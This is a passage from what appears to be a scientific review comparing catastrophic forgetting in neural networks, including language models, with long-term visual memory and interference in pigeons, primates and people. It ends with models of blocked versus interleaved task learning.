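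| Learning without forgetting | trains the network to keep giving its earlier answers to the new images | restricted in both | somewhat reduced |
| Gradient episodic memory | stores old examples and corrects any training step that would increase the loss on them | continued in both | not reduced |
| Replay | mixes stored old examples into the new training | continued in both | not reduced |

The first three methods restricted changes that could not have caused forgetting, which probably reduced their ability to learn. The two methods that store old examples could allow changes even within the range. Anthes and colleagues suggest that the stored examples show which parts of the range the old images occupy, so the network can use the rest. A larger network that learned five tasks of 40 categories showed the same contrast between EWC and replay.

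This comparison shows only a correlation, so they also controlled the changes directly. They trained a small linear network with 11 hidden units on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Before each training step on the second task, they multiplied the part of the step in the first readout's range by α and the part in its null space by β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the network remembered the first task as well as if they had frozen its hidden layer, and learned the second as well as an unrestricted network did. With α still at 0, lowering β impaired the new learning without improving memory.

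A deep network is harder to control in this way because a change in one layer affects all the later ones. Anthes and colleagues estimated the harmful directions from the gradients of the old task's loss and removed them from the training steps on the new task. This makes the overlap between the two tasks' slopes in the interference formula for deep networks close to zero. Forgetting nearly disappeared and plasticity fell slightly, a better compromise than EWC achieved. But the estimates go out of date as the weights change, so the researchers had to recompute them from the old task's data every 200 steps. In practice, the method is therefore more useful for analysis than for learning without old data.

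The null space also shrinks as tasks accumulate, because each new task adds directions that later learning should avoid. With 128 units and ten categories per task, the ranges of 13 readouts could span the whole layer, leaving no direction in which activity can change without affecting at least one readout.

### How much of what survives is memory

A diagnostic readout has to be trained on labelled images from the old task, and it learns something from them itself. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8 per cent to 0.0, and a new readout from its final layer brought it back to 41.5. Zero is below chance, so the network was presumably assigning every image to a later category. A readout trained only on the first task's images can't give those answers, so part of the recovery may come from choosing among fewer categories.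 Readouts from earlier layers reached up to 66.9 per cent, more than the network itself ever scored. They must have gained some of that accuracy by learning the task from general features, so they don't measure only what the network retained.

The most serious challenge to the conclusion that networks forget little inside comes from Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, who name *Diagnosing Catastrophe* among the studies they dispute. They argue that the loss should be compared with what the network gained from the task:

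relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it).

On a five-way task, the original readout might score 20 per cent before training, 85 just after and 25 later. It would have lost 60 points, or 92 per cent of its gain. A diagnostic readout might score 70 before training, because the network had already learned useful features from earlier tasks, then 85 and finally 71. It would have lost only 14 points, but that is 93 per cent of its gain. Hess and colleagues found this pattern in a network that learned 19 five-category tasks from MiniImageNet, a collection of photographs. Except on the first few tasks, diagnostic readouts lost nearly all of what training on the task had added, just as the original readouts did.

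They then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, and compared how well diagnostic readouts from the two networks performed on that task. Just after the task, the network that had trained on it led by 12 to 23 points, depending on which task they left out. By the end of the sequence its lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, so training on the other tasks alone could provide almost all the information that survived.

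Comparing against a network that skipped the task is a stricter control than the one Anthes and colleagues used. They compared accuracy after a task with accuracy before it, but later tasks keep improving the network's general features. Those improvements could keep a diagnostic readout above its earlier level even if the network had lost everything specific to the old task. A network that skips the task gets the same improvements, so the comparison removes their effect. The two experiments used different networks and images, and only Anthes and colleagues pretrained theirs, so Hess and colleagues' result may not fully apply to Anthes and colleagues' network. Still, it seems safer to conclude that an old task can be solved from the network's representation than to conclude that the network has kept what it learned from that task.

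Losing specific features also hurts later learning. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted one readout to the representations of all the copies together, in effect creating a learner that forgets nothing. On a task that neither this learner nor the ordinary network had trained on, the learner outperformed an untrained network by 36.5 points, and the ordinary network did so by 24.9.

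Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how such features disappear. They treat each feature, such as "yellow" or "curved", as a direction φᵢ in a layer's activity, and measure how much of the layer's capacity belongs to it alone:

*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)².

Two features at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If training turns both to the same direction at equal strength, each capacity drops to 1/2, and no later layer can distinguish which feature was present. Features can also become too weak to detect among the others. A rotation that keeps the features at right angles leaves their capacities at 1, and a new readout can fully compensate for the rotation.

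### When the network doesn't know the task

Anthes and colleagues told their networks which task each image belonged to and kept the old readouts fixed. In a class-incremental test, all categories share one readout, and training on new categories also changes the weights and constants that produce the old categories' scores. The readout can then become wrong even if the representation does not change. *Keep Moving* argues that the same reasoning about range and null space should extend to this case, but does not test it experimentally.

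*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) compared the types of test on three collections of photographs. The gap between the original and diagnostic readouts was much larger when the tasks shared a readout than when each had its own. The design of *Diagnosing Catastrophe* therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the role of the readout, and in class-incremental tests the readout may account for even more of the loss.

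They also found that networks pretrained on ImageNet lost almost nothing by the diagnostic measure, which matters for a comparison with an adult monkey. But they measured the loss in absolute terms. A pretrained network already has good features for most photographs, so a new task adds little that could later be lost. Hess and colleagues' objection would apply here too.

In networks without replay, the remaining signal for old categories is also fragile. Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory predicts that, after long training, this signal survives only in directions that the current task doesn't use. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, then gradually erases it. But weight decay also limits how large the activity for new categories grows, which partly protects the old signal, so its net effect can be either to preserve or to weaken that signal.

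### Facts that language models seem to forget

Arbitrary facts test memory better than photographs do, because a network can't infer them from general features. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented people with attributes such as a birthday, home city and university. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people.

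Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100 per cent after retraining at step 150, and 96 per cent after retraining at the end of the stage. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers in the test, so it must have stored them all along. It had lost the ability to produce them when asked, and Zheng and colleagues call this loss spurious forgetting. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed raised its final accuracy on old questions from 11 to 44 per cent, whereas the best of the other methods they tried reached 22.

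In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recovered apparently forgotten facts without retraining on old material. They trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers to questions about each group, such as a person's home city, came from separate lists with no overlap. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly.

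They attribute the collapse to what the facts have in common. Questions about home cities are similar, so they produce partly the same activity. Early in the new training, every correction pushes the network towards the cities on B's list. Because of the shared activity, these corrections shift the representations of the people in both A and B in the same direction. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the readout now produces cities from the wrong list.

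The recovery depends on a step, common in language models, that rescales a layer's activity to a fixed length. A large shared shift leaves less of that length for the differences between people. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift makes its answers about them worse, so training reverses it and A's answers return. Small changes specific to each fact also add up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

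When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A shared shift is one of the movements that Procrustes alignment corrects, so the collapse is an especially simple case of readout misalignment.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. For each block of weights, they computed the difference between the values before and after the new training, and removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. This restored most of the old facts but lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The old facts came back by themselves only when the new ones were arbitrary. When the model learned the manufacturers of real products, where the type of product is a clue to the manufacturer,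 the shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. They tested only one pretrained model, and they expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on realistic data.

### Whether the network can use what is left

Information that an experimenter can decode may be of no use to the network. Davari and colleagues give the example of shuffling the units of the last hidden layer. The shuffled layer contains the same information, but the old readouts now multiply each activity by the wrong weight, so the answers are useless. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Lost or Hidden?* that when a network has only a linear readout, losing access to a feature through that readout amounts to forgetting it.

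Researchers tracked individual features through a sequence of tasks in a ResNet-18. Many features that seemed to have vanished reappeared after a linear correction of the representation. This correction is more flexible than Procrustes alignment because it can also stretch and skew the representation. It recovered somewhat less as the number of later tasks grew, and a simple nonlinear correction did no better. Like a diagnostic readout, the linear correction requires data from the old task, but it also requires a record of the activity that those data used to produce in the network.

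A network could make such a correction itself if it kept a few old examples. Davari and colleagues stored five images per category, averaged the representations of each five after the whole sequence of ten tasks, and assigned every test image to the category with the nearest average. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 for ordinary training and the original readout. (They also used a different loss, which may account for some of the improvement.)

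Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replaying a small store of old examples was enough to keep the old categories separable in the representation, but keeping the readout accurate required a much larger store. Many boundaries can separate a few stored images perfectly, but most of these boundaries misclassify other images from the same categories. A monkey that keeps seeing old objects doesn't lack examples, so it could keep correcting its readout even if its representation changed.

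## Memory tests on monkeys, apes and people: what lasts and what is overwritten

In most long tests of visual memory, animals keep seeing old pictures while they learn new ones. A network trained this way would also forget less, so a high score after several years means little unless we know how often the animal saw the old pictures again.

### Thousands of pictures

Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005), in *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, trained two pigeons on photographs for 700 sessions. For each picture, they chose at random whether the bird had to go to the left or right food hopper, so a bird could succeed only by memorising each picture individually. New pictures came in sets of 20, and later 30. Once a bird got 85 per cent of a set right in two sessions running, the set joined a pool of old pictures, which supplied at least half the trials in a typical session.

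By the end, one pigeon's pool held 1,825 pictures, and it chose correctly on 73 per cent of them. To estimate how many it remembered, suppose that it knew a share *m* of the pictures and guessed on the rest. Its accuracy *p* would then be

*p* = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, so *m* = 2*p* − 1.

At 73 per cent, *m* is 0.46, or about 840 pictures. The estimates for the two birds, averaged over the last 150 sessions, were 845 and 822. The formula treats every picture as either known or unknown, and Cook and colleagues note that a larger number of partly remembered pictures would give the same score.

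Accuracy on old pictures fell slowly as the pool grew, though the birds learned new sets as quickly as ever. In the last six to nine months, the estimated number of remembered pictures levelled off while the birds went on learning hundreds more. If the estimates are right, they were by then forgetting old pictures about as fast as they learned new ones. The birds did forget, but far more slowly than the 1989 network, which lost all its earlier sums within 15 trials.

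The pigeons also rehearsed a great deal. A correct choice on an old picture earned food, and after a mistake the trial repeated until the bird got it right. Each session used 60 old pictures from a pool of 1,800, so each picture came back about once in 30 sessions. Half of all trials showed old pictures, which is a lot of rehearsal given that the robot models forgot almost nothing when a fifth of their old demonstrations stayed in the training data.

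Because the draw was random, some pictures stayed away for much longer than average. The birds' accuracy was still in the mid-70s on pictures they had not seen for more than 60 sessions, or two and a half to three months. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the memories could last without recent practice. Networks trained sequentially usually do worst on their earliest tasks, whereas the birds did best on the sets they had learned first, though those pictures had also reappeared most often.

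Joël Fagot and Robert Cook then gave baboons the same kind of task, again mixing old pictures into the training. Tufts Journal's *Smart birds* estimates that the baboons remembered 3,500 to 5,000 pictures and the pigeons 800 to 1,200. The baboons had not reached a limit after more than three years. Only two animals of each species were tested, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both species remembered far more than a network would after ordinary sequential training.

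People can learn pictures much faster when they only have to recognise them. In 1973 the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over several days, each only once. When they were later shown pairs of one seen and one new picture, they picked the seen one about 83 per cent of the time, which by the same formula means they remembered roughly 6,600 pictures. However, they were tested within days of seeing the pictures, and telling a seen picture from an unseen one is easier than recalling an arbitrary response to it.

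Cook and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by William Vaughan and Sharon Greene in which pigeons remembered some of 160 pictures for at least two years. Birds have no layered cortex like the primate ventral stream, so whatever allows an animal to accumulate visual memories for years is unlikely to be unique to primate visual cortex. An explanation based only on the anatomy of V1 to IT would also have to account for the pigeons' memory.

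Animals can also learn some of these associations from one trial. Cook and Fagot (2009), in *First trial rewards promote 1-trial learning and prolonged memory*, report that pigeons and baboons learned hundreds of picture-response pairs after a single exposure. They learned better if their first response to a picture happened to be correct and earned a reward, and the benefit was still detectable six to eight months later. That benefit can last even if the animals keep seeing all the pictures, so the long interval isn't evidence of memory without rehearsal. Learning from one trial is still a problem for models of learning. Interleaved training works in a network because many small steps, on all the items in turn, gradually lead to weights that suit them all. An animal that learns from one trial doesn't get those repeated steps unless it rehearses the item internally.

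### Objects worth looking at

Experiments on how monkeys learn the value of objects use fractals, which are computer-generated coloured shapes that a monkey sees only in the laboratory.

Griggs, Amita and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Neurons in the Superior Colliculus Discriminate Many Objects*, trained three macaques on between 72 and 96 fractals each, in sets of eight. Looking at four of the eight always earned a large amount of juice, and looking at the other four earned a small amount. After five days of training, the monkeys chose the better of two fractals more than 97 per cent of the time. Training lasted ten days in total, which gave each monkey about 100 rewarded trials with each fractal. On later days, when the reward no longer depended on the fractals, the monkeys still tended to look first at the ones that had earned more juice.

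The researchers refreshed each set with another 40 or 80 rewarded trials at intervals that ranged from one day to more than 450 days and were usually over a week. The monkeys' overall preference for valuable fractals therefore combines results for objects they had practised recently and objects they had not seen for a year. The refreshers do little harm to a study of how neurons respond to old values, which was Griggs and colleagues' aim, but they seriously complicate any measurement of forgetting. The researchers also did not compare a monkey's score on its first set before and after it learned the rest.

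Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value*, trained two monkeys on even more objects, 261 fractals for one and 312 for the other. Each fractal was followed by water, nothing or a puff of air. After several days without training, the monkeys still looked longer at the fractals that had brought water, though looking at them no longer brought anything. Neurons deep in the brain still distinguished the values about 20 days after the last training, but the monkeys' behaviour was tested after a shorter interval.

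In both experiments, every set of fractals had the same possible outcomes, and a fractal's appearance did not reveal its value. A network given this task would have to connect each new fractal to one of the same few outcomes without disturbing the old connections. The monkeys evidently could do this for hundreds of fractals, at least with occasional practice.

### Faces after decades

In *Bonobos and chimpanzees remember familiar conspecifics for decades*, Lewis, Wessling and colleagues (2023) tested whether apes recognised former groupmates that had died or moved to another zoo. The apes had been apart from these groupmates for at least nine months, so they couldn't practise recognising them in person during that time. The researchers showed 26 apes pairs of photographs for three seconds at a time, one of a former groupmate and one of a stranger of the same sex, and tracked where the apes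 looked.

On average, the apes looked about 0.24 seconds (roughly 11 per cent) longer at the groupmate than at the stranger. Unrelated apes had been separated for up to nine and a half years, and the difference did not shrink detectably over that period. One bonobo, Louise, had not seen her sister or nephew for more than 26 years. Over eight trials, she looked longer at both than at strangers, by an average of 0.78 seconds for her sister and 0.41 seconds for her nephew. In people, according to work that Lewis and colleagues cite, memory for others begins to decline after about 15 years but can last 48 years.

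This is some of the strongest evidence for visual memory without continued exposure, but the evidence that such memory lasts for decades is limited. The 26-year figure comes from one ape's response to two relatives. Only the apes at one site, the Kumamoto Sanctuary in Japan, showed a robust preference. They had more practice with eye-tracking, and their keepers could reliably separate them for testing, so the apes elsewhere may have been more distracted. There is also no score from when the apes were parted, so we can't tell how much they had forgotten. Looking longer at a face requires only that it seem familiar, which is much less than a monkey must remember to give each of 300 fractals its own value.

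Monkeys lose some skills when they stop practising. In *Evaluation of changes in the cognitive function of adult cynomolgus monkeys*, macaques learned to move a reward through a small maze with their fingers. They succeeded on 93.75 per cent of trials one month after learning and 92.5 per cent after two months, but only 79.38 per cent in the fourth month. This result may not hold for memory of pictures, but if the monkeys had learned a second maze during those months, researchers could easily have blamed it for the whole loss.

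### Many rules in a row

A 2026 experiment resembles the standard network test more closely, because the animals learned whole tasks one after another. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences taught three macaques more than ten rules for sorting photographs, in about 315,000 trials (Wang, *Visual Categorization*, 2026). The rules included living things versus objects, mammals versus other animals, and large objects versus small ones. The monkeys dragged each picture to one of two boxes and got juice for choosing correctly. Each rule usually applied for a week or two before another replaced it without warning, with new pictures.

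The monkeys learned most rules within a few days and applied them to pictures they had never seen. On the first rule, living things versus objects, they reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Later rules took about as long to learn as earlier ones, so the monkeys showed no sign of the loss of plasticity that affects some networks after long training. They did not generalise rules that depend on human culture. After up to six days on objects from Eastern and Western cultures, they sorted the training pictures with 88 per cent accuracy but only guessed on new ones, apparently because they had memorised the pictures instead of finding a rule. They could also learn a random division of 96 pictures, though more slowly than a meaningful one.

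The experiment shows that monkeys can learn many visual tasks in series, but it does not measure forgetting. A network can also learn tasks in series, and its forgetting only becomes apparent when someone retests it on the first task. The researchers did not report how well a monkey did on an early rule after it had learned several others. They did return to three of the rules with a larger collection of photographs, after first confirming that the monkeys did well on the original pictures. But they gave no score for this check, and a monkey that had forgotten the rule could have passed after briefly relearning it.

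Such a retest would be worth doing because the rules conflict. A photograph of a monkey might belong in the left box under one rule and the right box under the next, while the screen looks much the same. Accuracy on the first few unrewarded trials of an old rule that matched accuracy on the last trials before the switch would be good evidence of retention. Poor accuracy followed by very quick relearning would look more like a misplaced readout in a network.

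### What bonobos don't retain

Primate memory is much worse for some visual material. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed bonobos two screens, one after the other, each blue or yellow. One button was correct for one order of the two colours, such as blue then yellow. The other button was correct for the reverse order and for either colour shown twice. After at least 2,300 trials each, four bonobos had not learned to distinguish the two orders. Five students learned the same task almost immediately.

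In another test, two of the bonobos saw a single coloured square and had to pick it out from a pair up to ten seconds later. Their accuracy dropped quickly as the delay grew. Lind and colleagues suggest that an ape keeps only a fading trace of each stimulus, with no record of the order in which they appeared.

This result shows that durable memory in apes has limits, and that results from people don't automatically apply to other primates. Bonobos may recognise a relative after 26 years, but they have trouble remembering the colour of a square after a few seconds. The result isn't an example of new learning displacing old, because the bonobos never learned the sequences, and the coloured square was a passing event that they had no reason to store for good.

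### When practice undoes earlier practice

The clearest evidence of retroactive interference in vision comes from perceptual learning, the lasting improvement people gain by practising a fine visual discrimination. In 2005 Aaron Seitz and colleagues trained people on two tasks in succession, both of which involved judging very small differences in position. Training on the second task disrupted the improvement on the first, but only if the patterns in the two tasks had the same orientation and fell on the same part of the retina. The disruption was much weaker if people waited an hour before starting the second task.

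The interference formula for networks would predict the first of these results, because patterns that match in both respects activate more of the same neurons in early visual cortex than patterns that differ in either. The effect of the delay has no counterpart in an ordinary network, whose weights don't change when it isn't being trained. Some process in the brain evidently continues to stabilise the new skill after practice stops.

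In 2017 Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues found that extra practice can have the same protective effect almost at once. Their participants learned to detect a striped pattern hidden in visual noise and soon afterwards practised with stripes at a different angle. When the first training stopped around the point where improvement levelled off, the second training disrupted the first skill. When people continued practising well beyond that point, which psychologists call overlearning, the first skill survived, but they then had trouble learning the second. If several hours passed between the two training sessions, people could learn both skills without overlearning.

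Overlearning therefore shifts people towards stability in the stability-plasticity trade-off, at least for a while, and they do worse on the new task. Some older networks behave similarly. Their units pass the weighted sum of their inputs through an S-shaped curve that yields an output *y* between 0 and 1, and backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of this curve, *y*(1 − *y*). At an output of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, but at 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Long training on the first items pushes many outputs towards 0 or 1, where even a large error barely changes the weights.

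Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, call this result entrenchment and treat it as the opposite extreme from catastrophic forgetting. Their network forgot entrenched early items much less when it trained on later ones. Adding 0.1 to the slope reduces the difference in slope between activations of 0.5 and 0.99 to about threefold, and with this change the advantage of early items disappeared. An earlier simulation by Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph had found that the advantage remained, so it may also depend on the training material. This protection isn't general. Most modern image networks use units whose output doesn't level off at the top, and longer training has tended to make forgetting worse in those networks.

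The interference in people was total or partial depending on what it is measured against. The participants lost some or all of an improvement they had gained within the past hour or so, but kept the ability to see stripes and judge positions, which they had acquired over a lifetime. A network that starts from random weights has no such earlier learning, so the same failure to keep recent learning can reduce its performance to chance. Hess and colleagues recommend measuring a network's loss against what the training had just added, and by that measure the human loss looks considerably more like catastrophic forgetting. But the human loss depended on a short delay and closely matched patterns, and no comparable experiment shows that a visual skill practised for weeks disappears in this way.

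### Learning to read

Adults rarely undergo a lasting change in what they see, but children do when they learn to read. Reading adds thousands of hours of practice with a kind of image that no brain evolved to recognise. In adults who can read, a patch of the left ventral stream responds strongly to written words. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that reading takes over cortex that would otherwise serve other visual categories, an idea called cortical recycling. If this takeover damaged other visual abilities, readers might be worse at recognising faces than people who cannot read.

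In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues compared brain activity in adults who had never learned to read, had learned late or had learned at school. In people who read better, the word area responded slightly less to faces, while the right side of the brain responded more to them. This would fit a partial relocation of face processing. But the study compared different people, and schooling changes much besides reading.

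Scanning the same children over time avoids part of this problem. In a study published in 2018, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues repeatedly scanned ten six-year-olds before and during their first year at school. Within months, responses to words appeared in parts of the brain that previously had a weak preference for tools. Those parts seemed to keep their old preference while acquiring a stronger response to words, and responses to the other categories stayed largely stable.

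Marisa Nordt and colleagues found more displacement in a 2021 study that scanned children over a longer period, from one to five years. Regions that responded most strongly to words or faces grew, and those that responded most strongly to limbs shrank. Where the preference for limbs declined, the preference for words and faces rose, so some cortex appeared to change its role. The growth of face regions contradicts the simplest version of the fear that reading harms face recognition.

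A smaller region doesn't necessarily mean a worse skill. A region's preference for limbs can fall because it responds more to words, even if its activity still contains enough information to recognise a hand. The measurements inside networks also showed that a representation can change without losing information. Behavioural tests give little support to destructive competition. In 2021 Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues tested 97 adults from the same social background in India, some of whom could not read. Better readers were better at recognising faces and other objects, even after the researchers allowed for general ability and experience with tests. An earlier brain-imaging study from the same group, led by Alexis Hervais-Adelman, also found that literacy did not reduce the area of cortex that responded to other images.

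People who see well may find it easier to learn to read, or reading may come with other advantages, since nobody assigned these adults to schooling at random. A larger problem for the comparison with networks is that children who learn to read still see faces and limbs all day, so their training adds new material without removing the old. Reading therefore tests whether a new skill takes resources from old ones when training is interleaved. Cortex seems to be reallocated to some degree, with no known harm to recognition.

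### Children adopted abroad

International adoption comes closer to a real change of training data. People are usually better at recognising faces from the groups they grew up among. A child born in Korea and adopted in France sees almost only Korean faces at first and mostly European ones afterwards.

In 2005 Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues tested adults whom European families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees recognised European faces better than Asian ones, as French participants did, while Koreans who had grown up in Korea showed the opposite pattern. Several years of early experience had left the adoptees with no detectable advantage in recognising Asian faces. Entrenchment would have preserved such an advantage. It does seem to occur with words, since Mermillod and colleagues cite many experiments in which adults process words learned early in life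 faster and more accurately than words learned later.

The adoptees' reversed advantage is a difference between two scores, so it could arise with or without overwriting. Suppose a child recognises 70 per cent of Korean faces and 60 per cent of European ones, and as an adult recognises 75 and 85 per cent. The advantage has reversed although recognition of both kinds has improved. Nobody tested the adoptees before they left Korea, so how much they forgot is unknown. They may have lost a skill, or they may have missed the later practice that Koreans in Korea kept getting. A retraining test could help to distinguish these possibilities. If adoptees improved at Asian faces faster than French people with the same starting score, some of the early learning would have survived.

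Age complicates the result further. In 2010 Adélaïde de Heering and colleagues tested Asian children aged six to 14 who had been adopted by European families at roughly two years old or younger. These children recognised Asian and European faces about equally well. They had spent less time among Asian faces than the Korean adoptees had, so if later experience simply overwrites earlier experience, their advantage with Asian faces should have reversed at least as completely as the Korean adoptees' did. But they were also younger than the Korean adoptees when tested and had spent fewer years among European faces. Some may have known other adopted children, and all of them saw an Asian face in the mirror. Any of these differences could matter, and children's ages at adoption and the surroundings they are adopted into aren't random.

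Adults seem to be less flexible. In 2019 Elinor McKone and colleagues found that childhood contact with people of another group predicted better recognition of their faces, while contact that began in adulthood did not. If an adult who moves abroad still recognises faces from home, the main reason may therefore be that they learned less about the new faces than a child would.

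## Experiments that give people and networks the same tasks

Most animals in memory studies learned material, under conditions, that have never been used to train a network. Giving people and networks the same tasks in the same order removes some of these differences. Two experiments from Christopher Summerfield's group at Oxford did this with rules about trees and plants, and their results appear to conflict. In the first, learning one rule at a time helped people but made networks forget. In the second, people and networks showed interference under the same conditions.

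### Which trees to plant

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked people to choose trees for two virtual gardens. The computer-drawn trees varied in five steps from bare to leafy and in five steps from few branches to many. How well a tree grew and how many points it earned or lost depended on its leafiness in one garden and its branchiness in the other. A picture of the garden appeared before each tree, so people always knew which garden they were in, but nobody told them the rules or which features mattered.

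About 200 adults each did 400 training trials, 200 per garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting the other, a second switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and a fourth switched at random. Everyone then took the same test on 200 new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

Convolutional networks trained on pictures of the same trees and gardens behaved as the earlier experiments would predict. They were almost perfect in both gardens after interleaved training, but after blocked training they had mastered the second garden and their accuracy in the first had fallen to chance.

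People did best after blocked training. Those who trained on each garden in one long block outscored the interleaved group by about half a standard deviation. They did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, though they had seen only one such change in training, while the interleaved group had seen them throughout.

This comparison is between training orders, so it doesn't measure how much of the first rule people forgot. The blocked group could have forgotten some of it and still beaten a group that had never learned either rule well. Flesch and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored 55 per cent or less on the test, which may have removed some people who learned the second rule weakly and lost the first. Still, if the blocked group had forgotten as completely as the networks did, its members would have been guessing in one of the gardens, and they were not.

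### Two boundaries or one

Average accuracy is a poor guide to what people had learned. Let *x* be a tree's leafiness and *y* its branchiness, both measured from the middle of the scale. Suppose the rule is to plant if *x* > 0 in one garden and if *y* > 0 in the other. A learner who ignores which garden they are in can compromise by planting whenever *x* + *y* > 0, a single diagonal boundary. Leaving aside trees in the middle of either scale, the two rules give the same answer for half of the trees. The diagonal boundary gives the correct answer for all of these and half of the others, so it scores 75 per cent. A learner who has forgotten one rule and applies the other in both gardens also scores 75 per cent.

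Flesch and colleagues therefore looked at the pattern of errors. They measured how much each garden's irrelevant feature, such as branchiness in the leafiness garden, influenced people's choices. They also fitted two models to each person's answers, one with a single boundary at any angle and one with a separate boundary for each garden. They penalised the second model for its extra flexibility.

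The irrelevant feature influenced the blocked group less than the interleaved group. The two-boundary model had a clearer advantage in the blocked group, and the estimated boundaries were closer to the correct ones. The groups made random errors about equally often. A model in which people knew both rules but sometimes used the wrong one did not explain the errors, so the interleaved group seems to have learned less accurate rules. The two-boundary model had a slight advantage in the interleaved group too, so the difference was one of degree.

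Blocked training no longer improved accuracy when the researchers rotated both boundaries by 45 degrees, which made the rules hard to put into words. The blocked group still kept the rules more separate, but it made more random errors, and the groups' scores were about equal.

The benefit of blocked training also depended on prior knowledge. Before training, new participants arranged trees on a screen by similarity. With the original rules, people who had arranged them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training than people who hadn't.

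To give networks similar knowledge, Flesch and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed each tree into two numbers, which came to represent leafiness and branchiness without labels or rewards. They then froze the compressing part, attached new layers and trained those layers on the two gardens in blocks. The network still forgot the first garden, but less than before. Some of the improvement may have come from freezing the early layers rather than from what they had learned, although most of the interference had been in the later layers.

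Without an adult's lifetime of seeing, the standard networks needed 10,000 trials per garden, 50 times as many as people had.

### When blocks help people

People sometimes learn better when tasks are mixed than when they come in blocks. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2023), a review, cites evidence that mixed practice helps people learn sports, foreign languages, mathematical concepts and the styles of painters. Some earlier work suggests that blocks help with categories people can easily describe in words, and that mixing helps when people have to combine several features.

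*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024) reports a second benefit of blocked training. People read 200 short stories a sentence at a time and predicted what would happen next. Each story took place in one of two locations, which determined the order of events, though nobody told the readers this. People learned better when the stories were grouped by location than when they were interleaved. Models with a single set of knowledge for both locations did well with interleaved stories but suffered interference with blocked ones.

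In both experiments, similar material requires different answers in different contexts, and people have to discover that the context matters. A long block lets them work out one rule before they meet the other. This advantage may not extend to ordinary object recognition, where a cat has the same label in every context.

### A network that learns better in blocks

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) presents a network that reproduces the human pattern in the garden task. Its inputs were images of a blurred spot instead of trees. The network had to judge the spot's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs, called task units, indicated the current task as (1, 0) or (0, 1).

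An ordinary network of this kind forgets the first task after blocked training because it never learns to use the task units. Their values don't change within a block, so they can't help reduce the error. When the second block begins, the network retrains the same hidden units it used for the first task. Under interleaved training it has to use the task units, and about a fifth of its hidden units come to respond to the relevant feature of only one task.

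The first change that Flesch and colleagues made explains why people find interleaving hard. They made the task signal slow to change:

*m*ₜ = α *m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) *c*ₜ,

where *c*ₜ is the true task on trial *t*, *m*ₜ is the signal the network receives and α sets how much of the past carries over. In a long block, *m* settles near (1, 0) or (0, 1). But if the tasks alternate on every trial and α is 0.9, *m* only moves between about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The two tasks then look almost identical to the network, and it drifts towards the single diagonal boundary.

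This makes interleaved training worse but doesn't prevent forgetting when the tasks are trained in blocks. To prevent that forgetting, the network needs gating, which switches on different hidden units for different tasks. Suppose the weights from the two task units to a hidden unit are 2 and −2. The task units then add 2 to the hidden unit's total input in the first task and subtract 2 in the second, which usually brings the total below zero and silences the unit. A silent unit doesn't affect the answer, and backpropagation doesn't change its weights, so training on the second task can't overwrite what it learned in the first. When Flesch and colleagues set such weights by hand, the network stopped forgetting.

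The last step is for the network to learn these weights itself. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. Flesch and colleagues used a version called Oja's rule:

Δ*w* = η *y* (*x* − *y* *w*).

Here *x* is the list of all the unit's inputs, including the task units, and *y* is their weighted sum *w* · *x*. The second term stops the weights from growing without limit. If each input's average is subtracted first, the rule gradually turns the weights towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In this experiment, that direction is the difference between the tasks. The average task signal is (0.5, 0.5), so subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) for one task and (−0.5, 0.5) for the other. The two task weights therefore end up with opposite signs, as gating requires.

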